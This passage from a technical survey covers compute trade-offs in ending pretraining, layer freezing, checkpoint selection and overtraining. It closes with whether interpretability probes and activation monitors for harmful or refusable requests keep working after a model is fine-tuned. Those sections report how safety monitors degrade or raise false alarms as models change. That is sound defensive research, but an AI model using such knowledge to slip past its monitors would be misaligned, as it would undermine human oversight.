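| GPU-hours | 576 | 3,040 |
| Acceptance length | 3.552 | 3.578 |

Training from step 10,000 to step 55,000 added 0.026. Raising the learning rate during adaptation added 0.108 to the later checkpoint, about four times as much. The gain from the extra training was positive for all five kinds of adaptation data, but each comparison used the same two checkpoints, and most of the results come from single runs. The earlier checkpoint was also at a disadvantage because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule over 60,000 steps. The rate was still above 90% of its peak at step 10,000 and close to its minimum at step 55,000. A run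 planned to end at step 10,000 might have closed part of the gap.

Bie and colleagues calculate that the full pretraining saves as much compute as it used once the large model has generated about 3.5 billion tokens, and the shorter version does so after 0.65 billion. But the decision at step 10,000 is only whether to use another 2,464 GPU-hours. On their largest model, an acceptance length 0.598 higher than a rival draft model's saved about 880 GPU-hours per billion tokens. If savings are proportional to acceptance length, a further 0.026 saves about 38 GPU-hours per billion, and it takes about 64 billion tokens to recover the compute used by the extra training. Serving many requests at once would raise that number, because each token then takes less GPU time. Stopping early would be reasonable for a small service even if the 0.026 gain is real.

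### What freezing a layer saves

A developer who wants to continue can save compute by freezing layers, which means no longer updating their weights. Suppose a layer computes $y=Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The backward pass computes two things:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=g\,x^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W^\top g.$$

The first updates the layer, and the second carries the gradient to the layer before it. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Freezing a layer always removes the first. It removes the second only if nothing before the layer is still training, as Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *SmartFRZ*, explain. In a network with 32 equal layers, the savings from freezing eight are:

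| Frozen part | Share of total computation saved |
|---|---|
| Last 8 layers | 8% |
| First 8 layers, with the input embedding | 17% |
| The same, with stored outputs | 25% |

The last row requires storing what the frozen layers produce for each example, so that later epochs can skip the forward pass through those layers. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* proposes compressing the stored outputs because they take up a lot of space. Storing them saves little compute when a language model sees most of its text only once.

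Reducing computation may also fail to shorten training. *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025) notes that frozen layers can leave some machines with less work than others. A training step takes just as long if the busiest machine's workload hasn't changed.

### How freezing systems decide

The early systems relied on the finding by Raghu and colleagues that layers near the input settle first, although the very top layers were an exception. In a network of $n$ layers, their Freeze Training freezes layer $i$ after a fraction $i/n$ of the run. With equal layers, half the network is frozen on average, which saves about a third of the computation. The schedule is fixed in advance, with no test of whether a layer has settled.

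Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, added a test for fine-tuning. They sum each layer's gradients over an interval, call the result $\Delta_l$, and compare its length with that of the previous interval:

$$s_l=\frac{\big|\,\lVert\Delta_l^{\text{old}}\rVert-\lVert\Delta_l^{\text{new}}\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert\Delta_l^{\text{old}}\rVert}.$$

AutoFreeze scores each layer by how much its gradient sum changes. It freezes a layer if every earlier layer is frozen and the layer's score is among the lowest, for example below the median. On a large set of reviews, this cut the time to fine-tune the language model BERT from 52.5 hours to 27, and storing the frozen layers' outputs cut it further to 24.6. However, the rule can freeze layers that are still learning. Some layer always has the lowest score, even if all of them are learning quickly, and a layer that moves steadily in one direction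 scores zero because its gradient sum is constant.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *EGERIA*, compare activations instead:

1. Egeria copies the current model, rounds the copy's weights to 8-bit integers and runs it on ordinary processors while the main model trains.
2. It gives both models the same batch, and tabulates how similar each pair of inputs looks to the frontmost active layer. The difference between the two tables is the layer's plasticity.
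3. It smooths the plasticity and fits a line to the recent values. If the slope stays near zero for enough checks, it freezes the layer and moves on to the next.
4. It replaces the copy from time to time, and unfreezes everything if the learning rate drops by a factor of ten.

Egeria reached its target accuracies 19% to 43% faster than ordinary training. But because Egeria keeps replacing the copy, a layer that drifts at a constant speed could have constant plasticity and so be frozen.

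Li and colleagues first tested how much computation freezing layers could save when a finished network was available for comparison. They trained a ResNet50 image network to completion, then trained another and froze each layer once its CKA similarity to the finished network had stabilized. When fine-tuning on the CIFAR-100 photographs, this saved 48% of the computation, and accuracy was 81.75%, compared with 81.68% without freezing. The method can't be used on a new run because it needs the finished network, so they used such runs to train a small predictor, SmartFRZ, which decides when to freeze each layer from the history of 1,024 sampled weights. SmartFRZ also saved 48% of the computation on this task, but it reduced training time by only 29%.

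Training from scratch was harder for the older rules, at least in Li and colleagues' own comparison on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 76.9% | 780 |
| Fixed linear schedule | 75.5% | 626 |
| AutoFreeze | 74.1% | 682 |
| SmartFRZ | 76.8% | 621 |

Layers did not always settle in order from front to back. In one ResNet50 run, layer 30 stabilized before layers 10 and 20, possibly because residual connections let later layers behave like earlier ones.

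### Freezing in large transformers

*GradES* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective method for transformers, which freezes single weight matrices during fine-tuning. After half the planned steps, it freezes any matrix whose gradient changes by less than a threshold from one step to the next. On language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, this cut fine-tuning time by about half while keeping or improving accuracy. Attention matrices stabilized two to three times sooner than MLP matrices. Part of that gap may come from the measure, which adds up the changes over all entries and so tends to be larger for larger matrices.

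*TimelyFreeze* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases freezing on the hardware's schedule. When different GPUs hold different layers, freezing saves time only if another GPU is waiting for the result. The method measures each GPU's work with and without freezing, uses a linear program to minimize the time per training step, and picks which weights to freeze at random. It raised throughput on a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights by up to 40% with comparable accuracy. This is evidence that training tolerates some missed updates, but not that the frozen weights had settled, since they were chosen at random.

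*FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a simpler use in reinforcement learning, where freezing the two layers nearest the input raised a large model's throughput by about 10% and saved 37 GiB of memory. The figure comes from development runs in which other settings may also have changed. None of these three results shows that a test for settled layers can safely shorten the last part of a large pretraining run.

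### Layers that have to move again

A layer can look settled because the layers after it don't yet use what it computes. Take the network $f(x)=v\,w\,x$, where $w$ is the early weight and $v$ the later one. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $v$, so while $v$ is zero, $w$ receives no gradient and will look settled on any test. Once $v$ starts to grow, $w$ has to change too. If $w$ is frozen by then, training can only adjust $v$ to fit the value at which $w$ was frozen.

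Lowering the learning rate can also make a settled layer start changing again. Wang and colleagues tracked a ResNet-56 whose learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. The first group of layers was stable from about epoch 50 to 90, then changed again after each drop. Freezing layer groups at epoch 20 or 50 reduced accuracy by up to nearly 2 percentage points. Freezing before the decay also leaves the frozen weights with random scatter that the decay would have reduced.

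New data can reverse the order in which layers should be frozen. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 0.6-billion-weight model on Chinese text. Training only the first half of the layers gave a score of 29.4% on a Chinese exam benchmark, compared with 26.6% for training all the layers and 25.4% for training only the second half. Guessing among the benchmark's four options would give 25%, so all three models were weak and the result may not carry over to better ones. It is still a reason not to assume that early layers are finished when the data change.

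Unfreezing every layer at each planned change of data or learning rate avoids the most predictable failures. Changes in later layers aren't scheduled, so a frozen layer also needs to be tested occasionally by unfreezing it in a short branch and checking whether the branch improves by more than the noise floor.

### The price of a check and of a false stop

Whether a check is worth running depends on more than its own cost. Let $p$ be the probability that further training would bring nothing useful, $d$ the chance that the check recognizes this, and $f$ the chance of a false stop, in which it recommends stopping a run that would have improved. Let $S$ be the compute saved by stopping, $G$ the value of the missed improvement in the same units, and $c$ the cost of the check. Compared with simply finishing the run, following the check gains on average

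$$p\,d\,S-(1-p)\,f\,(G-S)-c.$$

The middle term contains $G-S$ because even a false stop saves compute. If $G$ is smaller than $S$, stopping is right whether or not the network is still learning, so no check is needed. This may have been true of the draft model.

Suppose 100,000 GPU-hours remain, the chance that the run has settled is 50%, and the missed improvement would be worth 400,000 GPU-hours over the model's lifetime. The developers can compute group losses on saved checkpoints for 200 GPU-hours, or train six short branches with learning-rate decay for 6,000. They can also run the branches only if the group losses look settled. With invented error rates, the three procedures compare as follows:

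| Procedure | $d$ | $f$ | Average cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group losses | 90% | 30% | 200 | −200 |
| Branches | 80% | 10% | 6,000 | 19,000 |
| Group losses, then branches | 72% | 3% | 3,800 | 27,700 |

The low-compute check alone saves no compute on average, because its false stops cancel out its savings. Stopping without any check would lose 100,000 GPU-hours on average. The last row assumes the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic, since both can miss a skill the reference inputs don't cover.

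Repeating a check makes a false stop more likely. If each check has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a run that is still learning, five independent checks would stop it 41% of the time. Requiring two negative results in a row reduces this risk. Keeping everything needed to resume limits the loss, because developers who notice a false stop can restart and lose time rather than the whole improvement, which shrinks $G-S$.

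### What a settled mechanism can still gain

Further training can be useful even if the mechanism no longer changes. For example, it may improve calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. If a model gives its answers a probability of 0.88 and 95% of them are correct, raising the probability to 0.95 lowers the average loss from 0.227 to 0.199. But dividing the logits by 0.68 has the same effect without training. Calibration justifies more training only if different kinds of input need different corrections that the developers can't easily make afterwards.

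Rare knowledge is a stronger reason to continue. If a fact appears once per 10 billion tokens on average, there is a 37% chance that the next 10 billion tokens don't contain it. The circuit that retrieves facts can stay the same while the weights store more of them, so the model could still be learning facts at a steady rate when every test of its circuits finds no change, and the average loss would hardly show this learning either.

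Developers can see this kind of progress by sorting factual questions by how often their answers appear in the training text. If accuracy is flat on common facts but still rising on rare ones, they can estimate what the remaining tokens would add. They can also compare that with training on text in which the missing facts are more common, which may take far fewer tokens.

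## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A finished run leaves a series of checkpoints, and its developers usually deploy or continue training only one. Once the loss levels off, many checkpoints have almost the same loss, so the developers have to choose between them based on other properties.

### What an equal loss leaves open

Checkpoints with the same loss can differ in accuracy and calibration. In an earlier example, two networks both had a loss of 0.527. One got eight of ten answers right and was overconfident by 8 points, while the other got all ten right and was underconfident by 41 points.

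Checkpoints with the same pretraining loss can also differ in how well they withstand changes to their weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained small language models with AdamW and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes. After fine-tuning to the same level on a new task, the SAM checkpoints had forgotten less of what they learned in pretraining than AdamW checkpoints that had the same pretraining loss.

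The last checkpoint is a sensible default, but its safety depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes 16 epochs of fine-tuning on long worked solutions. Scores held steady or improved to the end when the learning rate decayed, but when it stayed constant at the same peak, late checkpoints got worse on some tasks unlike the training data. Doubling that constant rate also made the model worse at mathematics, which it was training on.

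### Ranking checkpoints and stopping a run

Developers can use a validation score to choose among the checkpoints of a finished run, or to decide when the run should end. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two uses. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, and the larger ResNet-50 on two image datasets. For early stopping, they ended a run once the validation score had not improved for 20 epochs, then kept the best checkpoint so far. The measure of failure was the relative gap

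$$\Delta = \frac{m^*-\hat m}{m^*},$$

where $\hat m$ is the chosen checkpoint's test score and $m^*$ is the best test score at any epoch of the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap for networks trained with cross-entropy. Macro-F1 is a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Data and target score | After the run, by loss | After the run, by target score | Early stopping, by loss | Early stopping, by target score |
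|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

The target score worked better for choosing a checkpoint after the run, but on tabular data it was the worse signal for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest datasets leave about 135 validation examples, so each step is at least 0.74 percentage points, and accuracy can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving.

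On images, validation loss did badly in both roles, probably because the networks grew more confident. C-Loss is a bounded loss, so it limits how much any one wrong answer can count. Choosing checkpoints of the same networks by C-Loss cut the accuracy gap to 1.6%.

The study includes no transformers. Because $m^*$ is the highest of up to 20,000 noisy test scores, part of every gap is due to chance. The ranking of the criteria is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. Developers who can finish the run and keep its checkpoints don't need to use the same score to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep.

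### How the best of many scores overstates the gain

Suppose ten checkpoints would all get exactly 80% right on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 400 questions, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\cdot0.2/400}$, or 2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average 83.1%, which is 1.54 standard errors too high. Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the highest score would still average 1.5 points above a typical one, even though all ten checkpoints are equally accurate.

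Now let the checkpoints really differ, with a standard deviation of $\tau=0.5$ points, and let the noise specific to each score be $s=1$ point. With normally distributed differences and noise, the average gains of the top scorer over a typical checkpoint are

$$\text{apparent} = 1.54\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2} = 1.72,\qquad \text{real} = \frac{1.54\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} = 0.34.$$

Four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck. Four times as many questions would halve $s$, lowering the apparent gain to 1.09 and raising the real gain to 0.54.

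In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this selection bias in 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

### Fine-tuning with limited validation data

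Chang and colleagues treat the choice of a checkpoint as a decision made with limited information. They ask separately whether more validation data help, whether a rule beats choosing by validation loss, and whether it beats simply keeping the final checkpoint. One of their rules needs no correct answers. It finds the most common answer $a^*(x)$ among all $T$ checkpoints for each prompt $x$ in a set $J$, then scores checkpoint $t$ by how often it agrees:

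$$s_t = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{x\in J}\mathbf 1[a_t(x)=a^*(x)].$$

In 60 runs on mathematics problems, the validation set was increased from 32 to about 310 examples, and each chosen checkpoint was tested on separate questions. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Rule | Gain from more data | Gain over choosing by loss | Gain over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
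| Accuracy of generated answers | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement between checkpoints | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than keeping the final one. The other two rules worked better with more data, but neither clearly beat the final checkpoint. On average, both were equivalent to it within a tolerance of half a point, though individual setups varied. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions showed the same pattern with 1,024 validation questions. In those runs, choosing by accuracy scored 0.09 points higher than keeping the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

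Selecting a checkpoint by its agreement with the others requires no labels, but it favours typical checkpoints. If a model learns a skill only in the last two of ten checkpoints, this method can select one of the eight that lack it. It therefore works better for a run that has settled than for one that is still learning.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning without a validation set

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes those more likely. Quality can vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, and testing each one means generating many more answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use the training log instead:

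1. Collect the questions from the last 100 or so steps before the checkpoint.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty about each answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to question $q$ as $-\frac1T\sum_{i}\log p(a^i\mid a^{<i},q)$, and average it over all the answers to that question.
3. Keep the few percent of questions with the highest uncertainty.
4. Score the checkpoint by its average reward on those questions.

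The rule is based on the idea that success on the hardest questions predicts success on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about a billion weights or fewer on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds each, and tested them on four benchmarks. Their rule had the best or tied-best result in 20 of 36 comparisons, while the final checkpoint did in 7. In one of the clearer cases, the checkpoints chosen by the rule averaged 78.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.1% for the final ones.

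These results are promising but noisy. At 8 questions per step, the top 3% of a 100-step window is only 24 questions, and each checkpoint is scored on a different set. Nguyen and colleagues also chose that percentage based on accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks, which reintroduces some selection bias.

### Catastrophic overtraining

A later checkpoint can be a better base model than an earlier one but perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a set of conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one at 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3 points lower on instruction following and about 2 points lower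 on science questions.

Those checkpoints came from one run and so had different learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to each model's weights worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. With enough noise, longer pretraining improved the noisy model's predictions up to a point, then made them worse. The same pattern appeared when the models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

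Tuning the learning rate for fine-tuning only partly helped. In models with 30 million weights, longer pretraining still eventually led to worse predictions on pretraining text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and to worse performance on the task itself for two of the six. Smaller steps can protect a sensitive model, but they may be too small to teach it the new task.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from the largest strength $\sigma_1$ to the smallest. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ then disturbs its $d\times d$ weight matrices, learning feature $n$ changes the expected loss by

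$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

The feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but the larger weights that carry it also amplify the noise. With $2d\gamma^2=0.5$, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by a net 3, while one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late training adds mostly weak features, so if someone will disturb the model afterwards, more training eventually raises the loss it will have once disturbed.

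It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 2,300 for the better OLMo-1B checkpoint. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that models trained well beyond the usual 20 tokens per weight still did better after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning somewhat reduced the best amount of extra training. Long pretraining can therefore be worthwhile even if its last part makes fine-tuning harder.

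### Learning-rate decay, sharpness and forgetting

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of this sensitivity to learning-rate decay. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lowering $\eta$ raises this limit, so the weights can move into sharper regions, where each fine-tuning step does more damage to what the model has already learned.

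Calculating the sharpness of a large model takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues estimate it by adding slight random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions change. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, this estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to decay. In SmolLM3, forgetting after 500 fine-tuning steps and the drift of the model's representations rose at the same point.

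The timing suggests that decay affects sharpness, but a direct test did not confirm this. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without decay, the sharpness curves looked similar. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training data interfered.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each. Without decay, the base loss was 0.071 and 0.127 higher than with the best decaying schedule. After fine-tuning, the models without decay had the highest average score in all six comparisons, though the gains were small, at 0.3 to 1.4 points. In the 1-billion-weight model, decay made the loss two to three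 times as sharp.

A shorter learning-rate decay may be a compromise. In a 60-million-weight model, Watts and colleagues got the lowest base loss by decaying over the last 20% of training, but the best balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones by decaying over the last 5%. Decay probably isn't the only cause of the sensitivity, since Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their small-model runs and the longer runs were still more sensitive. But with their schedule, longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of training length.

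### When sensitivity grows but the mechanism looks unchanged

Group losses, similarity scores and circuits describe a checkpoint as it stands. They can all look settled while the model becomes easier to damage. Watts and colleagues approximate the damage by

$$\text{increase in loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. In their tests this usually overestimated the increase, so it works best as a rough upper limit.

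Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a loss of 2.515 and a curvature of 2, and a later one has a loss of 2.500 and a curvature of 6. Fine-tuning that moves the weights by 0.1 raises the losses to 2.525 and 2.530, so the earlier checkpoint ends up with the lower loss. If fine-tuning moves the weights by less than about 0.087, the later one still has the lower loss.

A model can become more sensitive to noise just by becoming more confident. If training only triples the last layer's weights, the same noise in earlier layers moves every logit three times as far. For an input with two possible answers and an initial margin of 0.4, the predictions with and without noise then diverge about 6.7 times as much, even though tripling the weights doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

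Once the mechanism has settled, further training may harm a model that will be fine-tuned or compressed. Low sensitivity to these changes is useful only for choosing among checkpoints that are already good enough, because a network that has learned nothing also has low sensitivity.

### A selection procedure

1. Fix the intended use, the tolerance and the list of candidates before looking at any scores. Include the checkpoint from just before learning-rate decay.
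2. Compare every candidate with the final checkpoint on the same questions. The top scorer is a poor reference because its score is probably too high.
3. Keep the candidates whose difference from the final checkpoint, including its uncertainty, lies within the tolerance. The noise floor shows how much of that uncertainty comes from training.
4. Choose among them with a test of the intended use.
5. Measure the chosen checkpoint once on questions that played no part in the choice.

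Suppose a candidate and the final checkpoint differ in correctness on 80 of 2,000 questions, with the candidate right on 46 and the final checkpoint on 34. The candidate leads by 0.6 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{80}/2000$, or 0.45 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5 points, not counting noise from training. With a tolerance of 2 points, the two would probably count as equivalent, but showing equivalence within 1 point would require more questions.

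| Intended use | Test within the equivalent range | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment without changes | Accuracy of generated answers, calibration | The final checkpoint |
| Deployment with weights rounded to 4 bits | The same scores after rounding | A less sharp checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | Short trial runs on a similar task | A checkpoint from before decay or after a short one |
| Further pretraining | Loss after a short continuation | The checkpoint from before decay |

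A checkpoint from before decay may fall outside the equivalent range because its own loss is higher. If the model will go through more training, the comparison in step 3 should therefore use scores after a trial run. Trial fine-tuning should bring all candidates to the same loss on the new task, because a checkpoint that has learned less of that task will usually have forgotten less too.

*A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes ranking checkpoints by a free energy when the later task is unknown. This criterion favors checkpoints with a low loss and a large volume of similarly good weights nearby, and developers can estimate it from pretraining data alone. However, the theory assumes that checkpoints are minima of the test loss, and real ones generally aren't, so a trial run on even a roughly similar task is probably a safer way to choose.

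## Deciding when interpretability results must be redone

By the time developers choose a checkpoint, researchers may have spent months studying an earlier one. Their claims about how the model works, and the tools behind those claims, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and lists of attention heads, are specific to the earlier checkpoint's weights. Further training can make the claims false even when the loss barely changes. Redoing the whole analysis at every checkpoint would take too much work, so it helps to know what to recheck first.

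### Three ways a snapshot expires

Suppose a layer's first activation is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the next layer uses it to decide whether to refuse. A probe that reads this activation is always right. Further training can make the result expire in three ways:

1. **The information is lost.** The activation becomes 0 for every request, and no other activation takes over. A new probe fails too.
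2. **The direction moves.** The second activation now carries the 1 or −1. The old probe fails, but a new one is always right.
3. **The model stops using the information.** The first activation is as before, but the next layer's weight on it has fallen to zero. The old probe is still always right, though what it reads no longer affects refusals.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) gives an example of lost information. In a model whose weights take only three values, a new probe found the right answer to 26.2% of four-option exam questions, where guessing would give 25%. A probe on the model's teacher reached 43.8%. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports that training a model to keep its activations close to a lossy reconstruction of themselves removed details of the text. New probes failed as well, yet perplexity stayed the same.

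Training can make a model start or stop using information that probes can read both before and after. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the models often ranked the texts the wrong way round, although probes separated the two groups well. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers about negated statements. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. Probe scores alone would have shown almost no change.

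Information about the correct answer can reach a model's output even when the model answers wrongly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the correct answer is either 0 or 1. The logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0, but the logit for 1 reveals the correct answer. Fitting a decoder to the logits as well as to the activations can detect such cases.

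### How fast a frozen probe can fail

A frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones, while a refitted probe is trained again at each checkpoint. In Dingeto's experiments, frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six cases tested. The information was still present, since a linear map plus a constant restored the probes' performance in all nine cases where Dingeto tried it. Fitting this map requires the same inputs at both checkpoints but no labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the representations had changed by more than the rotations that CKA and Procrustes distance ignore.

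Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Their prompts list several pairs of names and tasks, and a probe has to read which task belongs to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy, $F$ the frozen probe's final accuracy and $N$ the refitted one's, the loss splits into two parts:

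$$A_0-F=(A_0-N)+(N-F),\qquad 0.150=0.072+0.078.$$

The 0.078 arises because the old probe no longer fits the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the 0.072 as lost information. A refitted linear probe also does worse if the information has become noisier or is encoded less linearly. The 0.072 is itself uncertain, because refitted accuracy showed no clear trend in another test on the same series of checkpoints.

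Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen linear probes on two models after twelve kinds of update. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The type of probe mattered too:

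| What the probe detects | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

The last column matters most for a monitor that must raise few false alarms, and the probes rank differently on it. In the 42 cases where Duan tried refitting, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the failures occurred because the directions had moved.

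### Why some probes last

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. A probe trained at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B had an AUROC of 0.781 at that step. Its AUROC fell to a low of 0.716 at step 800,000 but was 0.743 at step 2,627,000, where a new probe reached 0.786.

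This probe differs from the short-lived ones in at least three respects, so it's hard to tell which one made it last:

- **Target.** Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a probe could last by recognizing difficulty without tracking the model closely. A test with random noise in the weights of an OLMo 3 model fits this explanation. The noise cut the model's average score from 0.50 to 0.29, but the predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probes of Dingeto and of Ravulapalli and Chadha had to recover details of one particular text.
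- **Design.** The lasting probe is a small transformer that receives activations from every layer. A different design, which adds small trained changes to the model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 between step 200,000 and the end of OLMo 3's pretraining. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 at their own checkpoint, too weak for a useful test of how long they last.
- **Training phase.** Step 400,000 is 15% of the way through the Apertus checkpoints. In Pythia, crosscoder features turned most around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. Fine-tuning also changes the data and often the objective.

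However, the name of a training stage doesn't reliably indicate whether results must be redone. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) examined some models trained with reinforcement learning whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models. A probe trained on the base model was very unlikely to fail on these models, but Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost 0.15 during reinforcement learning.

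Tsatsos's main experiment shows that a direction can turn a good deal before a probe fails. Suppose a probe's scores for two classes form bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the direction between the classes turns by an angle $\theta$ and the classes are equal, round clouds, the old probe keeps a separation of $d'\cos\theta$. An AUROC of 0.93 would fall to 0.90 after a turn of 30 degrees, to 0.77 after 60 degrees and to 0.60 after 80 degrees. A probe can therefore seem durable for a long time and then fail quickly, even if the direction turns at a constant speed.

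Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction for unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the angle did not predict the change. Measuring the old probe's performance on the new model is therefore better than inferring it from the angle.

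A monitor can stop working at its old threshold even if its AUROC is stable, because AUROC stays the same if all scores rise together. On harmless requests that sound harmful, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

### Sparse autoencoders on changed models

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computation than training a probe, so researchers would like to reuse an existing autoencoder after a model changes. They often can if they only need reconstruction. Tsatsos cites an experiment on Mistral-7B in which replacing the chat model's activations with a base-model autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the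 chat model's activations poorly.

An autoencoder's individual features are less stable than its reconstruction quality. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) applied autoencoders trained on six base models to the models' chat versions. Reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse, mostly because of the change in text rather than the change in model. But on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, the overlap between their active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. The overlap on ordinary text is probably higher.

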